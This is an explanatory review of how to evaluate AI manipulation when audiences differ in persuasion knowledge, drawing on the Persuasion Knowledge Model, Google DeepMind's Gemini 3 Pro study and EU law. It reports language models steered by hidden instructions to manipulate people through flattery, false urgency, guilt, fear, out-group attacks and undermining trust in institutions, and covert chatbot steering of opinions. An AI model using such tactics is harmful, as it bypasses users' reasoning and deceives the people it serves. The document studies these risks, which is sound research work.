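# Measuring AI manipulation when audiences differ in their knowledge of persuasion

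## Persuasion, manipulation and what audiences know about them

An AI manipulation evaluation tests how much a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) can change what people believe or do by unfair means, and how readily it tries. In a typical experiment, volunteers state an opinion, discuss the subject with a chatbot instructed to push them one way, and then state their opinion again. The researchers compare the shift with that in a control group that never spoke to the chatbot. They usually report an average across all participants.

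That average can hide large differences between volunteers. One may have spent ten years in sales and notice every technique the chatbot uses, while another may think of it as a kind of encyclopedia, with no motive to persuade. Consumer researchers have studied these differences for three decades, mostly in how people respond to advertisements and sales staff, and much of their vocabulary also applies to chatbots.

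### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication. A doctor who explains trial results to a hesitant patient is persuading, and so is a timeshare salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if the person still finds them convincing after scrutinizing them.

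Under this definition, whether influence counts as manipulation depends on how it works, not on its result. Using a made-up statistic to get someone to take a medicine they need is manipulation, while making an honest, well-evidenced case for an investment that later collapses is not. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. The definition excludes coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which changes how options are presented.

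Persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart in a real conversation. A seller who says "only two left in stock" may be stating a fact or creating false urgency, depending on how many are left. Praise, too, may be sincere. "Tactic" is the neutral word for a specific technique of influence, such as flattery, urgency or an appeal to guilt. Finding a tactic in a transcript does not by itself show whether anyone's reasoning suffered.

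Evaluators measure a model's propensity to manipulate and its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how far it changes people's beliefs or behaviour, compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues tie each measure to a kind of harm. Propensity is a proxy for process harm, the wrong done to a person by trying to get round their judgement, even if the attempt fails. Efficacy is a proxy for outcome harm, which requires that the attempt succeeds and that the change goes against the person's interests. It is a loose proxy because researchers cannot ethically run experiments that do people real damage. The law does not always recognise both kinds of harm. For example, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

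The Google DeepMind evaluation that Akbulut and colleagues report found no consistent link between propensity and efficacy. If there were one, a developer could count tactics in transcripts before releasing a model and skip the expensive experiments with people. One plausible reason is that propensity describes only what the model does, whereas efficacy also depends on the person it is talking to. For example, ten false deadlines will have little effect on a person who recognizes that the first is false.

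Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" efficacy because people may change their minds in response to a model's honest arguments as well as its manipulative ones. A large effect therefore shows that the model influenced people, but not whether it did so by manipulating them.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

The standard account of the audience's side is *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, by the marketing scholars Friestad and Wright (1994). They argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to deal with them. Wright had begun to describe this knowledge in 1986 with the "schemer schema", his term for the ordinary person's picture of marketers as people with schemes. The 1994 model turned this into a general description of an encounter between an agent, who is trying to persuade, and a target, the person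 the agent is trying to persuade. Both have goals, and the target actively pursues their own during the encounter.

The target brings three bodies of knowledge to it:

- Persuasion knowledge is what a person believes about how others try to influence people, why they do it and how to respond.
- Topic knowledge is what the person knows about the subject of the message, for instance what a decent winter coat costs.
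- Agent beliefs are what the person believes about whoever is persuading, including its nature, aims, interests and competence. Consumer researchers call this "agent knowledge".

Persuasion knowledge, in the model's sense, can include false beliefs, such as a shopper's belief that every compliment in a shop is a trick.

The agent likewise has knowledge of the topic, persuasion and the target. In *The Washing Knowledge Model*, Nielsen, Bellger and Siems point out that the original model also distinguishes the persuasion episode from the persuasion attempt. The episode is the behaviour that the target can observe directly. The attempt is the target's interpretation of what the agent is trying to do, and it can span several messages over weeks or months. Two people can observe the same episode and infer different attempts, or none.

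### One compliment, twice

A shopper tries on a coat, and the sales assistant tells her that the colour suits her. She takes the remark at face value. It pleases her, and it is also a little evidence, since the assistant sees many people in coats. She now likes the coat slightly more.

Then she hears the assistant say the same thing to the next customer about a different coat, and remembers that staff in shops like this one earn commission. Now she sees the compliment as a sales tactic. This step is recognition, which means noticing that a persuasion attempt is under way or which tactic is being used. She now takes the same words as a sign that the assistant wants a sale, and no longer as evidence about the coat.

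Friestad and Wright call this the change-of-meaning principle. Once a person recognises an action as a tactic, the action means something different to them, and they may discount it. The principle also applies to withheld information. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, give the example of a restaurant whose hygiene grade is missing from a review site. A diner with no idea why a business might leave it out will assume an oversight or a glitch, while one who has thought about it will suspect that the kitchen is dirty.

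All three bodies of knowledge mattered in the coat shop. The shopper knew that sales staff flatter people, which is persuasion knowledge, and she believed that this assistant stood to gain, which is a belief about the agent. If she had known exactly which colours suit her, the compliment would have had little influence on her in the first place. Customers can also fail to recognise persuasion. Nielsen and colleagues cite Campbell and Kirmani's 2000 finding that customers are less likely to use their persuasion knowledge when the seller's motives are hidden and the situation takes up their attention.

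Suppose the same shopper goes home and asks a chatbot which headphones to buy for her commute. It tells her that she has asked exactly the right question, that someone with her ear for detail will hear the difference, and that one particular pair is the best choice. The flattery is no subtler than the shop assistant's, and she has the persuasion knowledge to spot it, but she may not see a motive behind it. Nobody is visibly earning commission, and it is not obvious whether the agent is the program, the company that built it, or the shop whose website it runs on.

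How she interprets the reply depends on what she believes about the chatbot. If she thinks it has nothing to gain, she can treat the praise as a mannerism and the recommendation as information about headphones. If she thinks the manufacturer pays for placement, the whole reply changes meaning for her, as the compliment did in the shop. Or she may think chatbots flatter everybody because their makers want people to come back, in which case she can ignore the praise and keep the recommendation. Any of these beliefs could be mistaken, so she may correctly recognize a persuasion tactic or see one that isn't there.

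Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that this variety is normal. People have mental models of a chatbot, meaning assumptions about what it knows, how it produces its answers and whose interests it serves. One user may therefore hear expertise in output that another hears as a company script. In transcripts of conversations with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, they found people dismissing it as naive, a machine that believes whatever official sources tell it. These participants pushed back because they doubted the chatbot's competence rather than its intentions. Wardle and colleagues warn that aggregate results may mask such differences. Their evidence is qualitative, so it shows that these readings occur but not how common they are.

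### Coping is not the same as resisting

In the model, coping is whatever a person does in response to a recognised persuasion attempt, including arguing back, discounting it or accepting it. This is broader than the everyday sense of the word, which suggests defence, though a good deal of research has treated coping that way. *This is Advertising! Effects of Disclosing Television Brand Placement on Adolescents* describes coping as using one's persuasion knowledge to decide whether to be persuaded or to resist.

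The shopper who has seen through the compliment still wants to stay warm this winter at a reasonable price. She can ignore the assistant and judge the coat in the mirror, take the assistant's eagerness as a sign that there is room for a discount, or buy the coat at full price because she wanted it before the compliment. She might also estimate how much the compliment swayed her and adjust her opinion to remove its effect, which psychologists call correction. Gurney and colleagues point out that it is sensible for customers to be open with a business that seems to be helping them achieve their own goals and sceptical of one that puts its own goals first.

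Recognising a tactic can even make a message more believable. The four studies in Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* (2017) showed that drawing on persuasion knowledge can make a persuader more credible when people regard the tactic as trustworthy. A money-back guarantee might be an example, because customers know that it is meant to sell the product, but also that a seller of poor products could not afford to offer it.

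Most earlier work had found the opposite, that persuasion knowledge and scepticism go together. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents’ Knowledge* reviews studies of children and adults in which conceptual knowledge (understanding that a message is advertising) led to attitudinal knowledge (being critical of it). A credible explanation is that people who realise someone is trying to persuade them may feel their freedom is threatened and resist in order to restore it. But part of the pattern may come from the researchers' own methods. They usually bring persuasion knowledge to mind by describing only persuaders' bad motives, which could itself make people suspicious. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) compared this approach with a balanced version that mentions good motives too. Across three experiments with more than 2,500 participants, the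 two versions could differ in how much scepticism they produced.

This makes it hard for someone evaluating a chatbot to interpret a change of mind by itself. A participant who ends up agreeing may have missed every tactic, or may have noticed them all and found the argument good anyway. A participant who isn't persuaded may also have missed every tactic, and may have resisted just because she knows a lot about the product, such as headphones.

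### Where the knowledge comes from

According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, persuasion knowledge develops with age and exposure to marketing, although even young children have an elementary grasp of what advertisers do. Some of it comes from direct experience, such as regretting a purchase. Nielsen and colleagues describe knowledge of advertising as part of the media literacy that people acquire through socialisation and education. Persuasion knowledge will therefore vary with the kinds of selling that are common in a society and that children there are warned about, so adults of the same age in different countries may know quite different things.

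When people learn about persuasion tactics by encountering them, their knowledge lags behind the tactics. A forty-year-old has seen thousands of advertisements and dealt with hundreds of sales staff, but has had only a few years to learn about chatbots that hold a fluent conversation. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, note that the 1994 model assumed human persuaders, who, unlike these systems, cannot switch personality to suit each listener or call up huge amounts of information on request. A user who has never considered that a persuader might choose its personality has no reason to treat that personality as a tactic.

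There is also evidence that some of the old knowledge does transfer. Gurney and colleagues found that people reacted more critically to missing information in a conversation than to the same gap in an ordinary online listing, even when the conversation was with the Google Assistant, an earlier voice assistant. They suggest that conversation brings out the habits of inference people use on each other, such as wondering why somebody dodged a question. However, participants in the restaurant experiments were following ready-made conversations, and people have more to attend to when they are taking part themselves. A fair guess is that users are better prepared for tactics that chatbots share with people than for other tactics.

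### Extending the model to AI agents

Vonschallen and colleagues have proposed a successor for AI, the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. It has three stages, in which the AI's knowledge shapes its behaviour, and its behaviour shapes the user's response. The first stage, knowledge, has three parts. Self-knowledge is the AI's information about its own role, personality and abilities. User-knowledge is its information about the person it is talking to, from earlier data or from the conversation itself. Context-knowledge covers the remaining circumstances, including the topic and persuasive strategies. In the headphone case, these three might be an instruction to act as a shop's friendly adviser, the user's budget, and a list of the warehouse's stock.

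In the new model, "agent knowledge" means what the AI knows, but in Friestad and Wright's model it means what the target knows about the agent. Calling the latter "agent beliefs" helps avoid confusion.

Starting with the AI's knowledge is a practical choice. Researchers who studied older, rule-based agents could write the persuasive message themselves and show every participant the same one. A language model composes its own replies, which can vary even when the instructions are the same. Researchers can steer those replies only indirectly, by controlling what the model learns from its training or prompt. This complicates comparisons between audiences. If knowledgeable users change their minds less, they may be better at handling the tactics, or their questions may have led the model to use different ones.

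The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model is more useful for understanding the sender than the receiver. Its account of how users respond relies mainly on general theories of how people process messages and accept technology, and it does not describe what people believe about AI persuaders or how they come to believe it. The model also has little empirical support so far, and Vonschallen and colleagues describe their own evaluation study as preliminary.

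The older model has far more evidence behind it, but the evidence is concentrated in traditional advertising. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) count the effects demonstrated there as a major strength of the research. However, they say researchers lack an adequate theory of why these effects occur, and suggest looking to dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They also say the research needs to move beyond traditional advertising to content marketing, where companies publish articles or videos that people read and watch for their own sake.

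Both gaps matter for chatbots. Without a theory of why persuasion knowledge has the effects it does in television advertising, we have little basis for predicting whether it will have the same effects in a conversation with a chatbot. Content marketing also resembles a chatbot's recommendation in that the target may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade them. In the original model, people use persuasion knowledge only after they recognise a persuasion attempt. Nielsen and colleagues report that Isaac and Calder think people can also respond to hidden persuasion without consciously noticing it, through loose associations and general beliefs about how the media work. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* likewise reports research suggesting that people can use persuasion knowledge to resist automatically and unconsciously. If so, participants who say they noticed no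 persuasion may still have been resisting it.

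## Deciding whose response the result should describe

Suppose a team finds that a shopping chatbot shifts people's preferences by ten points on a 100-point scale. That result applies to the people the team recruited, given what they believed while reading the chatbot's replies. If the team had recruited former sales staff, or told everyone that a headphone manufacturer pays for recommendations, the shift might have been different. So before recruiting anyone, evaluators should decide which population the result is meant to describe and what to assume that population knows.

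Whose response the result should describe depends on the risk being assessed. A company about to release a chatbot cares mostly about its own users, who will know which company made it. A regulator may care about the whole public, including people who have never used a chatbot. Fraudsters look for people who are likely to be deceived, so testing scams on a cross-section of the public could understate the danger. What the same people know can also change over time, for example if a law required chatbots to name their sponsors.

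Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, lists findings from respected studies that appear to contradict each other. For example, some conclude that election campaigns persuade people, and others that they hardly ever do. He thinks many of these conflicts arise because the studies differ in their speakers, audiences, topics and settings, and he asks researchers to state which of these they studied and which they held constant. Studies of AI manipulation should report the audience's knowledge of persuasion in the same way.

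### What Google DeepMind's participants believed

The evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues is a good test case because it is unusually broad. They ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, such as how far they supported live facial recognition by the police, how they would split £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read a set of cards with arguments for one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal. The researchers told the model either to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering") or to pursue it without deceiving people or inventing misinformation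 ("non-explicit steering"). Everyone then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures only what a partisan chatbot adds to partisan reading material, not the total effect of exposure to one-sided arguments.

The researchers used cover stories to make the tasks realistic. They told people in the finance studies that they were beta testing an AI-driven investment platform, and people in the health studies that they were testing an AI-powered health platform. In the policy studies, participants believed local civic non-profits were partners in the research. These non-profits did not exist, and the researchers kept participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look them up. Participants learned the truth in a debrief at the end.

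Participants knew they were talking to an AI but had little reason to think it was trying to persuade them. In the Persuasion Knowledge Model's terms, the cover stories set their beliefs about the agent. A person beta testing a health app will probably assume the app is supposed to help.

The survey after the task gives some idea of how well this worked. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". The table shows their average ratings and one of the main outcomes, the share of people who switched sides among those whose first answer opposed the side being promoted.

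| Domain | Switched after cards | Switched, non-explicit steering | Switched, explicit steering | "Balanced" rating, non-explicit / explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 3.70 / 3.50 |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.56 / 3.47 |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 2.48 / 2.64 |

In policy and finance, the average participant leaned towards calling the chatbot balanced, even when it had instructions to manipulate them. But the ratings had standard deviations of between 1.2 and 1.4 points, so many participants must have disagreed, even though everyone was given the same cover story.

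The chatbot received its lowest ratings and had its weakest results on health. People who doubted the chatbot may have resisted it, but they rated it after the conversation, so some may have rated it low because it had failed to convince them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest other reasons for the weak results, including safety training that made the model duller on medical subjects. The health cards were also more persuasive than the others, perhaps because they were written as reviews from focus groups, so the chatbot had less to add.

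A result obtained this way applies most directly to a product that secretly steers people who think it is neutral. It is reasonable to worry about such products, but the result applies much less to a chatbot on a political party's website, whose visitors know what the party wants. Even for the secretive product, laboratory conditions differ from real life, and King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own announcement of the study, that the behaviour observed does not necessarily predict what happens in the real world.

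### Differences between countries and between tactics

The results differed clearly depending on where participants lived. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and with the US on four outcomes in each of the three domains, and found a significant difference in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference.

The tests cannot show whether Indians are more or less open to manipulation, because they pool the people who talked to the chatbot with the people who read cards. If Indians were simply readier to donate to a good cause, donations would differ between countries even if the chatbot had no effect anywhere. Something like this may have happened. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit money, but less likely to end up with a stronger version of their original belief.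 They also discussed different policies, such as farm subsidies, while British participants discussed high-speed rail.

A better test would measure the gap between the chatbot and the cards within each country, then compare the gaps across countries. If they differed, persuasion knowledge could be one explanation, since people learn about selling from the sales tactics they encounter. Testing that explanation would still require measuring people's persuasion knowledge.

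The comparison between the two kinds of instruction is also hard to interpret. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue (the researchers' term for a tactic on their list of eight) under explicit steering, against 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, the versions differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. The explicitly manipulative version did better in each of those three comparisons, so the instructions had some effect. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so we don't know how many more the manipulative version used in finance or health.

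Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to when the conversations contained attacks on an out-group or attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them.

Recognition could explain the result for fear and guilt. A guilt trip is fairly easy to spot, and a person who spots one may start to see the whole conversation differently, as the shopper did with the compliment. But the study did not ask participants whether they had noticed any tactics. The model also chose when to use each tactic, so a participant's resistance may have prompted the guilt trip rather than resulted from it. The correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests, so some could be due to chance.

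The reason guilt failed matters when applying the finding to a different audience. If these participants saw through it, guilt might work well on people who are worse at recognizing manipulation. It should fail on them too if it is simply a poor tactic. The study collected data on participants' AI literacy, and on their financial literacy in the finance studies, but the published results are not broken down by either.

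### How an average depends on who is in it

The problem can be stated exactly. Take everyone who has the same persuasion knowledge *p*, the same topic knowledge *t* and the same agent beliefs *a*. Among those people, the effect of the chatbot is

effect(*p*, *t*, *a*) = average outcome after the chatbot − average outcome in the control group.

There is one such number for each combination of the three kinds of knowledge. The average effect in a population is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by how common the combination is:

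average effect = sum of share(*p*, *t*, *a*) × effect(*p*, *t*, *a*).

The average effect combines each kind of person's share of the population with the chatbot's effect on that kind of person. If an evaluation reports only the average, readers can't separate the two.

A simple example uses a single piece of knowledge, whether people are aware that the AI intends to persuade them. Say that the chatbot shifts unaware people by 12.6 points and aware people by 6.3. (Both figures come from an experiment on beliefs about the AI, discussed below; the shares that follow are invented.) In a sample where 20% are aware, the average is

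0.8 × 12.6 + 0.2 × 6.3 = 11.3 points.

Now suppose that 70% of the public is aware. The average effect on the public is

0.3 × 12.6 + 0.7 × 6.3 = 8.2 points.

The evaluation would overstate the effect on the public by more than a third, even though the researchers ran the experiment correctly. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the overstatement.

The error equals the difference between the two effects (6.3 points) multiplied by the difference between the two shares (50 percentage points), or about 3.2 points. If either difference is zero, so is the error. An evaluator can therefore ignore a kind of knowledge if it is as common in the sample as in the population, or if people with and without it respond the same way.

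When neither holds, the evaluator can reweight, as in the example, but only if it is known how common the knowledge is in the population and the sample contains people of every relevant kind. For beliefs about AI, there may be no survey to consult. If a cover story leaves almost nobody aware of the AI's intent, the sample has too few aware people to give more weight to, and no statistical method can recover how such people would have responded. Evaluators who might later want to apply their result to a better-informed public need to include some better-informed participants from the start.

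Reweighting also assumes that aware people in the experiment respond like aware people outside it. That may be wrong, because a participant who has just read a notice about the AI's aims could react differently from a user who worked them out alone, or who read a similar notice six months ago and has half forgotten it.

### Could a single average be enough?

There is a serious argument that deciding whose response to describe is unnecessary. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) draws on a series of randomised trials to show that Democrats and Republicans both change their minds in response to information. His main claim is that everyone updates "in the same direction by about the same amount", so the two groups, which start with different views, remain apart.

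In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) reported 20 survey experiments in which persuasion occurred regardless of people's background characteristics. According to Druckman's summary, Coppock's later work found the same pattern across party, age, education, race and gender.

If people respond alike, one of the two differences in the rule above is zero, so the average from almost any sample is a good estimate for almost any population. This would explain why researchers often get usable results from online panels that look little like the public.

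Some of the chatbot evidence is consistent with this. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports similar effects among participants who had opposed the chatbot's position beforehand. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly tried to steer users' opinions on a universal basic income, found larger effects among the platform's heaviest users and among people who had reported moderate AI use. But most of the differences between subgroups were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

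But Coppock's evidence is about groups such as Democrats and pensioners, and people within each group may differ in persuasion knowledge. If 40% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are aware of a chatbot's intent, and awareness halves its effect, as in the example, both parties will move by 10.1 points on average. A researcher who compares the parties will find parallel persuasion, even though unaware people in each party move twice as far as aware people.

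Persuasion knowledge should matter more for manipulation than for honest argument. Coppock's claim concerns persuasive *information*, and a good fact may be about equally useful to a naive reader and a suspicious one. But flattery and false deadlines lose much of their force once a person sees what they are for. The experiments behind *Persuasion in Parallel* were not designed to test this difference.

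Topic knowledge is a more familiar exception. The political scientist David Broockman told The Ringer that it is easier to persuade people about things they know less about, which is why he doubted that one new adjective would change anybody's view of Donald Trump. The largest comparison of AI with expert humans provides some support for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argue with 6,923 people in Britain. The AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which seems to support Coppock, but it was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

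That is a difference in the AI's lead over human persuaders, and it doesn't directly measure how far the AI moved each group. If knowledgeable people are harder for anyone to persuade, the lead would shrink among them for that reason alone.

People's existing views may also matter. In earlier experiments with 76,977 British adults, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect of 9.4 points, but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. Part of this gap could arise because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move only ten points further. Druckman describes the wider evidence on prior attitudes as unsettled, with some studies finding that firmly held views are harder to shift and others finding persuasion however strongly people feel.

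Parallel persuasion therefore seems a sensible default assumption for people who differ in party, age and similar traits, at least when the messages are mostly informative. An evaluator with a limited budget could reasonably worry less about matching the public on those traits. But Coppock's comparisons do not separate people by persuasion knowledge or beliefs about AI, so they give no reason to assume that people who differ in either respond alike.

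### What current studies leave open

The two large British projects show how easily studies can overlook what participants believe about the persuading agent. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI. That was sensible for a fair comparison between the two, but the AI's results average over people who thought they were talking to a machine, people who thought they were talking to a person, and people who weren't sure. These results therefore don't show how persuasive a *labelled* chatbot would be.

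The 2025 project collected measures of political knowledge and trust in AI. The researchers gave these to the models, along with age, party and other details, to see whether tailoring would make the arguments more persuasive. Tailoring added only about 0.4 points on average across all methods. This suggests that information about the audience did little to help those models persuade. It doesn't show whether the audience's knowledge affected how much people changed their views, since a model may fail to exploit a difference that exists.

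Combining studies does not solve the problem either. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. They estimate that about three quarters of the wide variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Neither the type of model, the format of the conversation nor the subject explained this variation on its own. The three together seemed to explain most of it, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that this could be an artefact of fitting many factors to few studies.

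Audience knowledge was not among the factors, and could hardly have been, because the coding scheme describes participants only by where the studies recruited them and whether they came from the general population or an educated group. All seven studies drew on online panels, mainly in the US. People on such panels take a lot of surveys, and some may have learned to suspect that a study's stated purpose is not its real one. If so, they differ from the public in the kind of knowledge that matters here.

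The missing information takes few words to state. For the Google DeepMind finance studies, a full description of the result might be "the effect on crowd workers in the UK, the US and India who believe they are testing an investment platform and have not been told that its AI favours one fund". A reader could then see that the result may not apply to customers of a bank whose chatbot openly sells the bank's own funds.

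### Does influence still count as manipulation if people notice it?

In the example with a 70% aware public, aware people contribute 4.4 points of the 8.2-point effect. If manipulation has to be hidden, one could argue that more than half of the measured effect isn't manipulation, and that the evaluation should describe only unaware people.

Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), for example, describes online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. This view is attractive because it explains what is distinctive about being manipulated. We can argue with or walk away from someone we know is trying to persuade us, but we can't do much about an influence we don't know is there.

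In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk (2022) disagrees that manipulation must be hidden. He argues that manipulators want their influence to work and don't care whether it shows the other person good reasons. They often hide what they are doing because hiding helps, but they don't have to. Akbulut and colleagues borrow Robert Noggle's idea, from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state". This idea doesn't require concealment either, because a mental state can be faulty even if the person knows how it came about.

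Guilt trips are the hardest case for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A man whose mother sighs, "I'll just spend Christmas alone, then," may know exactly what she is doing, even say so, and still cancel his holiday. His noticing seems an odd reason to deny that she manipulated him. If manipulation means bypassing *or impairing* a person's reasoning, this can still count, because guilt can distort his judgement even when he knows what she is doing.

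Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that he gave in to pressure, which is a different wrong, or that something did remain hidden from him, such as how strongly the guilt was affecting him. The second reply is more interesting for evaluators because it shows that "noticing" is too vague. A person can be aware that a chatbot wants to persuade them and still miss its tactic, or spot the tactic and still believe a false statement that comes with it.

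The last of these looks common. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People could not have worked out which claims to disbelieve from a disclosure that the persuader had an agenda.

Evaluators can measure manipulation without deciding whether it has to go unnoticed. If they report the effect separately for participants who were aware and those who weren't, and say what the aware participants were aware of, readers on either side can find the number they need. Leaving out the aware participants would build one side of the dispute into the result and hide cases where people recognize the manipulation and it still works.

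### The person EU law has in mind

Legislators also have to decide whose response matters. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans, which apply only where significant harm occurs or is likely. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

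The Act's recitals, the introductory notes that guide its interpretation, mention both techniques that people are not consciously aware of and techniques that they are aware of but cannot control or resist. An evaluation that counted only participants who were unaware of the influence would therefore miss some of what the Act is meant to prevent.

The first ban refers to "a person or a group of persons" without specifying how knowledgeable that person is. EU consumer law is more specific. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, most sales practices are judged by their effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice targets a particular group, the standard is the average member of that group. Groups that are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity get extra protection if the trader could be expected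 to foresee the effect on them.

Under the directive's recitals, courts must use their judgement about how the average consumer would typically react. This is not a statistical test, so an average effect has little bearing on it. The average effect in the worked example is 8.2 points, but some people move by 12.6 and the rest by 6.3, and a court would have to decide which group the average consumer resembles. A reasonably observant person might be expected to know that a shop's chatbot is there to sell things, which points to 6.3. If the same chatbot posed as an independent adviser, even an observant person could be fooled, and 12.6 would be the better guide.

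In its 2024 judgment in *Compass Banca*, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions. This leaves room for experimental evidence about how reasonably careful people actually behave. To be useful to a court, that evidence would need to include the effect on people with a stated level of knowledge, as well as the average effect on everyone who signed up.

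The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities does not include ignorance of persuasion. A healthy, well-paid forty-year-old who has never considered that a chatbot might have a sponsor isn't in any of the listed groups, and would have to rely on the first ban. The list does include people whose economic situation makes them easier to exploit, such as those deep in debt, who might be unusually receptive to a chatbot offering a quick loan. An ordinary online sample may contain too few of them to affect the average or to analyse separately. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work. An evaluation meant to address the second ban would have to recruit such people deliberately, with appropriate ethical safeguards, and report their response separately.

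## Measuring what participants already know

To report a chatbot's effect separately for people with different knowledge, evaluators have to measure that knowledge, preferably before the conversation starts. In Google DeepMind's finance studies, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a three-question financial quiz at the end of the task. One question was whether shares in a single company are safer than a fund that holds shares in many. By then, some people in the control group had read on a card that a fund spread across 500 companies stays balanced if one of them fails. The chatbot may have made the same point when promoting the safer fund. A correct answer could therefore reflect what participants knew before the study or what they had just read.

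If the conversation can raise a person's score, the high scorers in the chatbot group will include some people whom the chatbot has just taught. They and the high scorers in the control group may then differ in many ways, so comparing the two sets of high scorers is no longer fair. Asking the questions before the conversation avoids this problem, but questions about persuasion can put people on guard.

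### What persuasion questionnaires capture

There is no standard measure of persuasion knowledge. In most studies, people report their own knowledge, and researchers often write or adapt the questions for the kind of persuasion they are studying.

Researchers distinguish lasting ("dispositional") knowledge from knowledge that becomes active in the moment ("situational"). The shopper in the coat shop had known for years that sales staff flatter people, but she applied that knowledge only when she heard the assistant repeat the compliment. An evaluator can measure only lasting knowledge before a conversation, and has to wait until afterwards to ask participants what they thought that particular chatbot was trying to do.

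The main questionnaires on lasting knowledge capture quite different things:

| Instrument | Example | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated persuasion knowledge (2001) | Agreeing that "I can see through sales gimmicks used to get consumers to buy" | The person feels able to spot sales tactics |
| Advertising scepticism (1998) | Disagreeing that "we can depend on getting the truth in most advertising" | The person disbelieves advertising |
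| Understanding of sponsored content (2018) | Agreeing that brands appear in television programmes to "sell products" | The person agrees with correct statements about sponsorship |
| Recognition of sponsored content (2018) | Saying whether each of three clips contains advertising | The person can find the advertising in those clips |

The self-rating is the quickest, with only six statements. Bearden, Hardesty and Rose (2001) developed it in *Consumer Self-Confidence* as part of a broader measure of how confident people feel as consumers. It therefore measures only how able people think they are.

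Obermiller and Spangenberg's scepticism scale measures disbelief, so somebody could get the highest score without being able to name a single tactic. According to PsyToolkit, a website for running psychology experiments, scores can range from 9 to 45, and in the original study undergraduates averaged 27.9 and academics 33.8. The academics may have known more about advertising or just been warier.

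The Persuasion Knowledge Scales of Sponsored Content come closest to measuring knowledge. Sponsored content is advertising inside other material, such as a soft drink shown in a television drama. The full set of scales has 47 items in nine components. Six concern understanding, such as who pays for the soft drink to be shown, and three concern evaluation, including scepticism.

The developers tested the scales on 614 people. Those who were more sceptical about advertising in general scored slightly lower on most kinds of understanding, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.18. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) These correlations are weak, but because they are negative, they don't support using scepticism as a substitute for knowledge.

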